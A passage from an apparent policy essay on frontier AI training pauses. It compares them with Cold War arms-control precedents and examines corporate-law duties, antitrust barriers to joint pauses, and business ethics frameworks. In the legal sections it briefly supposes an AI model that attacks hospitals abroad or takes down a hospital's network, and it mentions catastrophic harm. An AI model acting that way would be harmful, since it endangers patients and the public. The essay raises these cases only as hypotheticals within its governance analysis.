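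Outsiders could check much of what the United States did next. It began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in 1971, the press covered the work widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to a converted site. But this may not have persuaded the Soviet military. The head of a Russian research institute later said that the military wouldn't have believed the Americans whatever they did. American intelligence agencies made matters worse. The CIA kept a secret store of toxins, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in "Polyakov's Run" (2000) that the FBI had also used double agents to tell Moscow, falsely, that American biological weapons work was continuing in secret.

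Soviet diplomats responded. They had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American officials noticed signs that the Soviets might accept a separate biological one. In March 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a draft, and that August the two governments presented identical texts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The two superpowers had weakened Britain's original proposal considerably. The convention has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another of cheating can take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

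Around 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked alongside its military laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed infected meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Arab News' *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* rightly accuses both superpowers of cheating, but the CIA's cache was tiny compared with the Soviet programme.

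Nixon's decision probably helped produce the treaty, since it would have been hard to ban biological weapons while the United States was still making them. The Soviet programme is good evidence that a state will break a treaty when nobody can check compliance. It is weaker evidence that the United States should have kept its own weapons, because the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons even while the Americans had theirs, and the United States could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons with or without them.

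An AI company is in a similar position if it gives up one narrow capability. It could refuse to build a model that designs pathogens without losing many customers, even if a rival secretly built one. A company that stops frontier training gives up much more, and only its lead would protect it if a rival cheated.

### Three pauses in nuclear testing

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times during the Cold War to limit nuclear testing by stopping tests before they had a treaty.

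| | 1958–61 | June 1963 | 1985–87 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the first side gave up | All Soviet tests | American tests in the atmosphere | All Soviet tests |
| How much it needed them | Less than usual, because it had just finished a series | Fairly little, because it could test underground | Less than usual, because its modernisation had slowed |
| Could others check? | Large tests, yes. Small underground ones, often not | Yes | Mostly, and American scientists later put instruments near the test site |
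| What the other side did | Stopped after seven months | Paused its own tests | Carried out more than 20 tests |
| What agreement followed | None | A partial test ban, signed eight weeks later | No joint halt, but talks on verification |

In March 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. All three governments hurried through further tests before they stopped that November. Negotiators then spent almost three years on a permanent ban but couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

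The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and cited the French tests as its justification. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a series takes months to plan, so the Americans concluded that the Soviets had been preparing it while their diplomats were still negotiating. President Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet tests began.

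McDonnell (2023) argues in *Working with the Adversary* that cooperation between nuclear rivals lasts longer when neither expects the other to gain an advantage, when leaders care about results many years away, and when cheating is hard to hide. By the end, the 1958 moratorium met all three conditions poorly. The Soviet Union broke it openly, after preparing its tests in secret. An AI company could similarly pause training while its engineers designed the next run, then resume with a burst of work that made up much of the lost time.

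The collapse also made later offers harder to accept. ACDA (2025), an official history of the US arms control agency, records that after 1961 the United States opposed every proposal to suspend underground tests without a formal agreement. Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, remembered that many of President Reagan's officials were determined "never to be taken in again". If an AI company's first pause ended the same way, its rivals might dismiss a better pause years later.

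Kennedy made a smaller offer in June 1963, when he said at American University in Washington that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The Soviet Union paused its own tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, agreed on a text in ten days, and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

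Kennedy's pledge only partly explains this speed. Both governments had been looking for a way to improve relations since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that they had already agreed to hold the talks. Negotiators also avoided the old quarrel over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away by its fallout, without inspections.

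After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground. Scoville (1977), a former US arms control official, complained that the treaty became the basis for expanded weapons programmes. It ended most of the fallout, which greatly benefited public health, but did little to slow the arms race. China and France refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

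### Why Reagan refused and Congress later agreed

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985, four months after taking power. It was to last from 6 August to the end of the year, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. He renewed it several times, and it lasted nineteen months. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test.

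Reagan's officials had several reasons to refuse. The United States was halfway through building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own. Some officials also thought the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. His officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defence system. Soviet papers from the following year give this suspicion some support, since they discuss how test limits could hold back American work on space weapons.

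Gorbachev also announced the moratorium badly. He wrote to Reagan on 28 July and went public the next day, which left no time for private discussion. The Americans took this as a sign that he didn't expect them to agree, and quickly published a counter-offer inviting Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada. Moscow dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Each government had reason to think the other was mainly seeking publicity.

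The moratorium had some benefits. According to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry, Moscow let American scientists bring earthquake-measuring equipment near its test sites in Kazakhstan, which it had long resisted. Experts from the two governments met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. In 1990 the two governments ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. Bidgood and Revill cite scholars who think Gorbachev's persistence also began to reduce Western distrust. That effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else he did in those years.

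Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Much the same concession had failed in 1985, but by 1991 the United States had largely finished its new weapons and the Cold War was over. A year later Congress restricted American testing by law, and the United States stopped. That restraint has lasted, although the comprehensive test ban treaty has still not taken effect. A company whose offer gets no answer may therefore be making it at the wrong time, though few developers could wait six years to try again.

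### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. They included artillery shells, warheads for short-range missiles, and weapons on surface ships and attack submarines. According to *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998), Bush planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others in the United States. A few hundred bombs stayed in western Europe. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert and cancelled several missile projects.

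Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to withdraw Soviet tactical weapons to central bases and destroy many of them. Observers expected more than 10,000 to be withdrawn. Gorbachev also took about 500 long-range missiles off alert.

These weapons had become more of a burden than an asset. American generals had less use for nuclear shells in Germany after the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, dissolved that July. Some American admirals already wanted nuclear cruise missiles off their surface ships. The Soviet government was short of money, and one of its officials estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Bush's even stronger motive was his worry, after a failed coup in Moscow in August, that the Soviet government might lose control of its nuclear weapons as the country broke up. He badly wanted those weapons in safe storage, and he could give up his own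 with little loss to encourage this.

Bush also prepared Gorbachev for the announcement. An American diplomat briefed him that morning and apparently left a written summary, and Bush then telephoned to discuss it. Bush listed the steps he wanted the Soviet Union to take, but promised to carry out his own either way. He could act quickly because withdrawing weapons, unlike ratifying a treaty, did not require the Senate's approval.

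No inspectors checked the withdrawals, and a Carnegie Endowment (2000) commentary notes that the two governments agreed on no standards for carrying them out. It uses the withdrawals to question whether unilateral cuts would be enough for long-range weapons. Susan Koch, a former US defence official, writes that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its fastest fall ever, but that nobody is sure how much of its promise Russia kept. More than thirty years later, US officials still estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, a class of weapon no treaty has limited.

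Moscow might have withdrawn many of them anyway. It was already bringing tactical weapons home from the other Soviet republics when Bush spoke, according to Bunn and Holloway. But Baglione (1997), in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, finds that neither Soviet decline nor domestic politics is enough to explain what the two governments did, and partly credits their leaders. The speed of Gorbachev's reply supports her finding, since several of his senior advisers doubted that Bush was sincere and he had to win them over within days.

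### Research on when rivals respond

Bunn and Holloway compared nine cases in which the superpowers restrained themselves without a written agreement. They found that the method that worked most often was a conditional offer, in which the first side says what it will do and what it wants in return, and continues only if the other side complies. Five of the nine cases were of this kind, including the test pauses of 1958 and 1963. Three were closer to Osgood's method of making concessions without requiring a response, and one was tit for tat.

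A conditional offer specifies what the rival must do, and protects the leader who makes it from the charge of giving something away for nothing. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional offer made in the 1960s after the missile crisis. But they think the step with the greatest effect was an unconditional one, Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. Deep cuts in conventional forces across Europe followed. Soviet conservatives complained that the West had given too little in return, and many who agreed with them supported the coup against Gorbachev. A chief executive who gave up a company's lead and got nothing in return might also lose the job.

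Large concessions can also fail completely. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and said economic weakness had forced them on him. After Kennedy increased American military spending, Khrushchev abandoned his latest round of cuts.

Bunn and Holloway chose the attempts they considered most important and left out Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium, the best-known failure. A company therefore can't use their nine cases to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

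Rose (1988) made the first systematic study of American initiatives, in *U. S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives When Do They Work?* He examined six, only some of which the Soviet Union had answered. He looked at how the two sides bargained, what the Soviet Union stood to gain or lose by responding, and whether domestic and international conditions favoured a response. In a 1992 article, *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives*, Rose drew lessons from six cases in which a state made one conditional offer instead of a series of concessions.

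One case in Rose's book is the American effort to limit missile defences. In 1967 President Johnson delayed deploying a system and proposed talks to the Soviet Union, which had already started building one around Moscow. In Bunn and Holloway's account, the Soviet government at first refused to discuss missile defences, and Johnson came to support deployment. The Soviet government agreed to talk in 1968, and American satellites showed that work had stopped at one of the Moscow sites, which was two thirds finished. Nixon kept the American system small, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. All three of Rose's factors were present. The offer was specific, each side could save money by accepting it, and each had satellites to check what the other was doing. The Soviet Union was probably responding to Johnson's threat to build his own system as well as to his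 restraint.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) is much more sceptical, saying that extensive research found "virtually no empirical evidence" that other countries hold back when the United States does. This is too strong, since Gorbachev answered Bush within eight days, but it is a useful warning against assuming that one side's restraint caused the other's. In most of the successful cases the other side had its own reasons to stop, and an initiative may have worked mainly by giving it a convenient moment to do so.

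### What an AI company could copy

The same few conditions recur in these cases, and a company could meet some of them.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Could an AI company meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides can spare what they give up | Biological weapons in 1969, tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 | Yes for some narrow capabilities, but not for frontier training |
| Both are at a similar stage of development | Missing in 1985, present in 1991 | Partly, because companies keep their training schedules secret |
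| The other side can check | Atmospheric tests in 1963 | Yes, if it shows an outside evaluator its schedule and chips |
| The first side says what it wants in return | 1963 and 1991 | Yes, though competition law limits what it can offer |
| Leaders talk privately beforehand | The 1960s and 1991 | Probably only with its government's help, for the same reason |
| The first side can afford to wait | Gorbachev waited nineteen months | Not if its lead is only a few months |

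Anthropic could have chosen a better time to postpone its training run. It did so in the same month that it released two new models, so a rival could dismiss the delay as Reagan dismissed Gorbachev's. A company could answer this suspicion by pausing partway through a run, when stopping is obviously expensive, but it still wouldn't know whether its rivals were about to start their own runs or had just finished them.

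The Cold War cases are also easier than the AI one because two countries owned nearly all the weapons. McDonnell advises governments to keep the number of participants small. If each rival independently has a 70% chance of following a company that stops, the chance that everyone stops is 70% with one rival and about 17% with five. A company could improve its chances by asking only its two closest competitors to respond, just as the 1963 test ban was worth having without China and France. But the Soviet Union had used France's tests as an excuse to resume its own, and a developer that wanted to end a pause could use Meta or xAI in the same way.

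Inspectors can count warheads, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in secret. This difference matters less for the 1991 withdrawals, because nobody counted those warheads. Biological weapons are probably the closest comparison to software. A laboratory can grow a new stock from a small sample, and Biopreparat was able to hide its work because the same equipment can make vaccines. Data centres also have ordinary uses, though a frontier training run needs far more equipment than a germ laboratory.

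A company that withholds a model can also reverse course much faster than a state that has destroyed its weapons. The United States would have needed years to rebuild its biological weapons plants, but a company can release a withheld model the same day. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want others to respond to choose measures that are costly and difficult to reverse. A company could follow this advice by committing the chips reserved for its next training run to customers who only run existing models, under a contract with a fixed end date. An outside evaluator could confirm the terms.

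## Whether a company's duties differ from a state's

Alexander compares a careful AI company to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The comparison works only if a company may reason as a state does when refusing to disarm. States have good legal and moral grounds for refusing or leaving a treaty, but most of them don't apply to a company.

### What entitles a state to refuse

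Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't joined it unless that state consents. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that limits on a state's independence cannot be presumed. A government that refuses to sign an AI treaty therefore doesn't break that treaty by doing what it prohibits.

Some duties bind a state whatever treaties it has signed, such as the ban on genocide. States also have a general duty not to let activities on their territory seriously harm their neighbours. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland across the border in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration panel held Canada responsible. By the same reasoning, a government that stayed out of every AI treaty might still be responsible if a developer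 on its territory had a model that attacked hospitals abroad.

A state that never agreed to a limit has a good legal defence for exceeding it, but companies don't have the same freedom to refuse. Congress can regulate Anthropic without its consent, and a hospital can sue it for negligence without having a contract with it. A company that never agreed to a limit can say only that lawmakers haven't yet imposed that particular limit.

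Most arms control treaties have a "supreme interests" clause that lets a state leave. The usual justification is that no government can promise to let its country perish. The International Court of Justice took a similar view seriously in 1996, when it advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal but could not decide whether this was still true when a state's survival was at stake.

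A company's survival matters less to other people than a state's does. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its customers would switch to a rival, most of its staff would find other work, and its creditors would sell its assets, including its model weights. A careful company therefore has some reason to worry about the buyer. Companies write exit clauses into their contracts, but a court can decide whether the conditions are met. For instance, a buyer can often abandon a merger if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". When the German healthcare company Fresenius used such a clause in 2018 to abandon its purchase of the drug maker Akorn, it had to persuade a Delaware judge that Akorn's troubles were bad enough.

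AI companies can change their own safety policies much more easily than states can leave treaties. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it may rewrite the framework without claiming that anything extraordinary has happened, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days.

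A government also has a duty to protect its people. If it gave up a weapon that a hostile neighbour kept, and the neighbour then invaded, its citizens could fairly say it had failed them. Nobody has given an AI company the job of defending a population. When a company says it must keep building so that China doesn't get ahead, it is relying on its government's duty. The government may ask for the company's help, but then the government should decide how much risk to accept.

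A company doesn't have a state's duty to protect a population, so it can stop alone more easily. It would mainly disappoint its investors and customers, whereas a state that disarms alone may wrong the people it was supposed to protect. The company can still argue that everyone is safer with a careful developer near the front, but it needs evidence of those consequences and can't rely on a state's right to refuse a treaty.

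### Whether directors are legally bound to race

Directors' duties to shareholders generally don't force an AI company to race, although people often say that directors owe shareholders the highest possible profit. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law puts the board of directors in charge. Directors must inform themselves properly and act loyally in the company's interests. If they do, courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges don't replace the directors' decision with their own.

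*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) is close to the case of an AI company that holds back a capability while its competitors release theirs. Nineteen of the twenty major league baseball teams played night games, but Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights. He thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, claiming that the refusal was losing the company money. An Illinois court dismissed the case and said that directors don't have to follow other companies in their field, even if their own company is losing money. The judges also noted that the neighbourhood's decline might eventually hurt the team.

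The law limits what directors can do for the public at shareholders' expense. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted to protect its culture of public service. He held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. So Alphabet's directors would take some legal risk if they announced a pause for humanity's sake, whatever it cost investors. They would take very little if they said that an accident could lead to lawsuits, drive away customers and bring harsh regulation, which a board worried about a dangerous model could honestly say.

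Directors can also get into legal trouble for carelessness. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue Blue Bell's directors after the company's contaminated ice cream killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim over Boeing's 737 Max, which settled for $237.5 million. Such claims are hard to win because the shareholder has to show bad faith. Still, an AI company's directors face more legal risk from ignoring repeated warnings about a model than from delaying it.

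Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors even more freedom. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and don't make a choice that no person of sound judgment would approve.

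This test is so loose that a board could probably defend either a six-week pause or a decision to continue. Few people can enforce it. In a listed company, shareholders need to hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. A hospital that lost its network to a model could sue for its own damage, but not over how little weight the directors had given its interests. Companies can also give up benefit corporation status, as Musk's xAI, which started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, did in 2024.

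Anthropic added its Long-Term Benefit Trust because the law leaves directors so much discretion. As the company described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees would hold a special class of shares and gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. They choose their own successors. Trustees don't run the company and can't order a pause, but they can choose directors who would. Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of the other shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore gives a cautious board considerable protection from impatient investors, unless nearly all of them agree to change it.

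OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a commitment that, on questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a release.

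OpenAI's directors therefore can't claim that they have to release a dangerous model for the shareholders' sake. They could still argue that OpenAI serves humanity best by staying ahead of less careful rivals, which is the usual argument for not holding back until others agree to do the same. The Foundation is also a less independent check than it sounds, because most of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began.

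A stock market listing mainly adds duties to be truthful, and it doesn't create a duty to race. Investors who bought shares in an offering can sue over a serious misstatement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic said it had paused a training run and secretly continued, it could face claims from investors as well as anger from its rivals. But shareholders who lost money because of an honestly described pause would have a weak case. Shareholders with enough votes could try to replace the directors, and that threat probably puts more pressure on a board than the law does.

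### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law is a much more serious obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down alone doesn't break it. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts won't consider any justification for them. Agreements to limit output are usually among these, and a pact to stop training and releasing models looks a lot like one.

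Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics code that forbade its members to compete on price. The society said low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that competition was dangerous in their profession.

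Developers who agreed to pause would be making nearly the same argument, that competition makes them careless. They could point out that the engineers banned price competition on every project, however simple, whereas a pause might apply only to models that failed a particular test. Building clients could also ask about an engineer's record before hiring him, while the people most at risk from frontier AI are, as Felstead notes, mostly outside any transaction. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic for that reason, but no company can count on it.

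Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses, so if a pact cost subscribers $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion. The Sherman Act also has criminal penalties, although prosecutors normally save them for secret price-fixing and similar schemes.

A lawsuit of this kind came within a week of Amodei's first essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay the day it appeared. They also cite the July letter from AI employees. They say they wouldn't object if each company slowed down independently.

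The plaintiffs' claim looks fairly weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by rivals. Praising an essay doesn't commit anyone to a pace of development. Altman's reply, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, helps the companies because he said OpenAI would start work without waiting for an exemption. But courts have sometimes found an agreement without a meeting or a signature. In 1939 the Supreme Court found one among film distributors that had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, knew the others had it too, and then accepted its terms. If Anthropic published exact terms for a pause and its rivals adopted them one after another, the plaintiffs would have a better case.

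Lawyers roughly distinguish sharing safety information from coordinating business decisions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing information about attack methods and model flaws as fairly safe, and discussing training investment, release dates or the pace of development as much riskier. The table combines that advice with Felstead's analysis of different kinds of pause.

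| What the companies do | Legal risk in the United States | How it would affect a race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One delays its own training run | Very low, because there is no agreement | It depends on whether rivals choose to follow |
| They exchange details of attacks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates | It makes models safer but slows nobody |
| They use the same safety test, and each decides what to do about the result | Fairly low | A company finds it harder to ignore a failed test |
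| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Considerable, because one company's failed test can halt another's work | It could produce a joint pause without a direct pact |
| They sign a pact to stop together | High, and a court might reject any justification | Each gets the clearest assurance about the others |

Felstead points out that commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties make a pause work but also prove that an agreement exists. The least risky arrangements therefore give a company the least assurance that its rivals have stopped.

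### Standards, government orders and exemptions

Companies can write common safety standards if each remains free to set its own schedule. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write such standards. But companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who helped vote down the use of plastic pipe by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to grant the steel makers immunity from a plastic pipe manufacturer's lawsuit. An AI standards body would be safer, legally and otherwise, if it admitted smaller developers and published the evidence for its rules.

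Regulators can also tell companies in advance what they won't prosecute. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did this for sharing technical information about cyber threats. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's competition work, said on 17 September 2026 that the department might update that guidance for AI. He offered any frontier developer a meeting and said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In April the department's acting competition chief, Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" but warned AI companies against unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

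A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security says this often takes months, which is too slow when a model is already in training. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and when Felstead wrote, they had only opened an inquiry into replacing them. Favourable guidance would restrain only the federal agencies, so state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

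An order from the government would be the simplest solution. Felstead argues that if Congress required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, the companies would be obeying the law, and nobody could call that a conspiracy. Encouragement from officials isn't enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price, and held that officials' knowledge or approval of the scheme gave the companies no immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force, so the companies that signed it probably couldn't use it to defend a joint pause.

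The Defense Production Act, a wartime law, might help. It lets the president authorise companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against competition claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Congress wrote it mainly to help companies produce more in an emergency, so it isn't clear that an agreement to slow down would qualify.

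Rivals may jointly ask for a law that imposes a policy even if they may not agree among themselves to carry it out. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors don't break the Sherman Act by lobbying together, even for a law that would hurt other businesses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore jointly propose a mandatory pause to Congress. A company that really wants its rivals restrained has no good legal excuse for not doing so.

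The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules, but Trump can veto them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking. It would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. These rules would make a pause easier to verify but wouldn't require one.

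The last route is an exemption from competition law, which would let the companies make their own agreement. Congress exempted a kind of self-restraint in 1990, when it gave television companies three years to write joint guidelines on violent programmes, and the main networks published a common set in 1992. An AI exemption could have a similar time limit and cover only pauses that follow a failed safety test. An article in Lawfare proposed modelling one on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for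 a coordinated slowdown.

Regulators and competition experts mostly dislike the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that companies asking for new regulations and an exemption at the same time were seeking "barriers to entry" against newcomers. He was speaking personally and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that his company was already having such conversations with Anthropic and Google and didn't need a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

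The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from competition experts of varied politics. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One wrote that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another worried that officials who accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition would soon accept other social goals too. According to Mondaq, Woodward and Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's competition division, both think existing competition law leaves room for legitimate safety work. They are probably right about testing and shared warnings, but companies still have no lawful way to promise one another a pause.

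European law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on economic matters bans agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission enforced that ban by fining Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the same article allows an agreement that brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. In 1999 the Commission let companies that made nearly all of Europe's washing machines jointly stop selling the least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit to society. Developers could use this case to defend a joint refusal to release a dangerous type of model, but the Commission isn't known to have said how it would treat a pause in AI training.

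### States can make the pacts that companies can't

Competition law does not apply to agreements between states. States can agree to limit almost anything, as long as they don't violate a few basic rules such as the ban on genocide. The oil-exporting countries in OPEC openly set limits on production, partly to raise prices. Executives of private oil companies could go to prison for making the same agreement. When an American trade union sued OPEC under competition law in 1978, the courts dismissed the case.

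The usual advice against acting alone suits a government better than a company. A government that wants mutual restraint can invite its rivals to negotiate and refuse to move until they sign. It has little reason to weaken its defences first unless doing so would help the talks. A developer can hold back alone, but it takes a legal risk if it negotiates a joint pause with its rivals. As the Valassis case showed, it may take some risk just by inviting them. An AI company that says it is waiting for its competitors to agree may therefore be waiting for a pact that its own lawyers would tell it not to sign.

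A company can reasonably wait for a law or a treaty between governments, and it can join its rivals in asking for one. In the meantime, the legally safest way for it to hold back is to do so on its own.

### Friedman and the United Nations

Legal permission to stop doesn't settle whether a company ought to. The best-known argument for leaving such decisions to governments is the economist Milton Friedman's "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" (1970). Friedman saw executives as employees of the shareholders, who usually want as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He thought an executive who spent more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests required was taxing shareholders or customers without having been elected. In his view, activists who can't persuade voters to limit pollution shouldn't get their way through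 a company's managers.

On Friedman's view, an AI company should release a profitable model if the law permits it and the release poses no serious commercial danger. It should leave any wider limit to Congress. This view fits Meta and Google better than Anthropic. Friedman accepted that people can set up a corporation, such as a hospital, for a purpose other than profit, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anthropic's investors bought shares in a company whose charter names a public benefit, so they had notice that its managers might give up some profit to pursue it.

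Friedman also assumed that shareholders could spend their profits on good causes themselves. But Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales pointed out in "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017) that a company can often avoid causing harm much more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it later. A shareholder who cares about clean rivers would rather have the factory not pollute than receive a larger dividend and pay for a clean-up. The argument is even stronger for AI, since no dividend would let a shareholder recall published weights or reverse a catastrophe.

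The UN Human Rights Council endorsed a very different view in 2011. Its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted, give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies and give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights. A company has this responsibility even if its government is unable or unwilling to meet its own duty, and even if national law requires less. The Guiding Principles aren't legally binding, but companies including Google and Microsoft have publicly committed to them.

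A company that accepts human rights responsibilities can't excuse harm by saying that governments have failed to agree. This applies to training and internal use as well as release, whenever they put people's lives or other rights at risk. The company also can't make up for violating some people's rights by doing good elsewhere. This would be awkward for an AI developer that accepted a serious danger to the public and cited its safety research as a defense.

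But the Guiding Principles don't specify exactly when a company should stop. Ruggie wrote them with harms such as forced labour and polluted water in mind, where investigators can usually identify the victims. A frontier developer has to judge a small chance of an enormous harm, and the principles set no acceptable level of risk. Under them, companies should deal first with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. It is hard to see how a company could remedy a disaster that killed most people. For a model on the company's own servers, though, careful testing and good safeguards might be enough.

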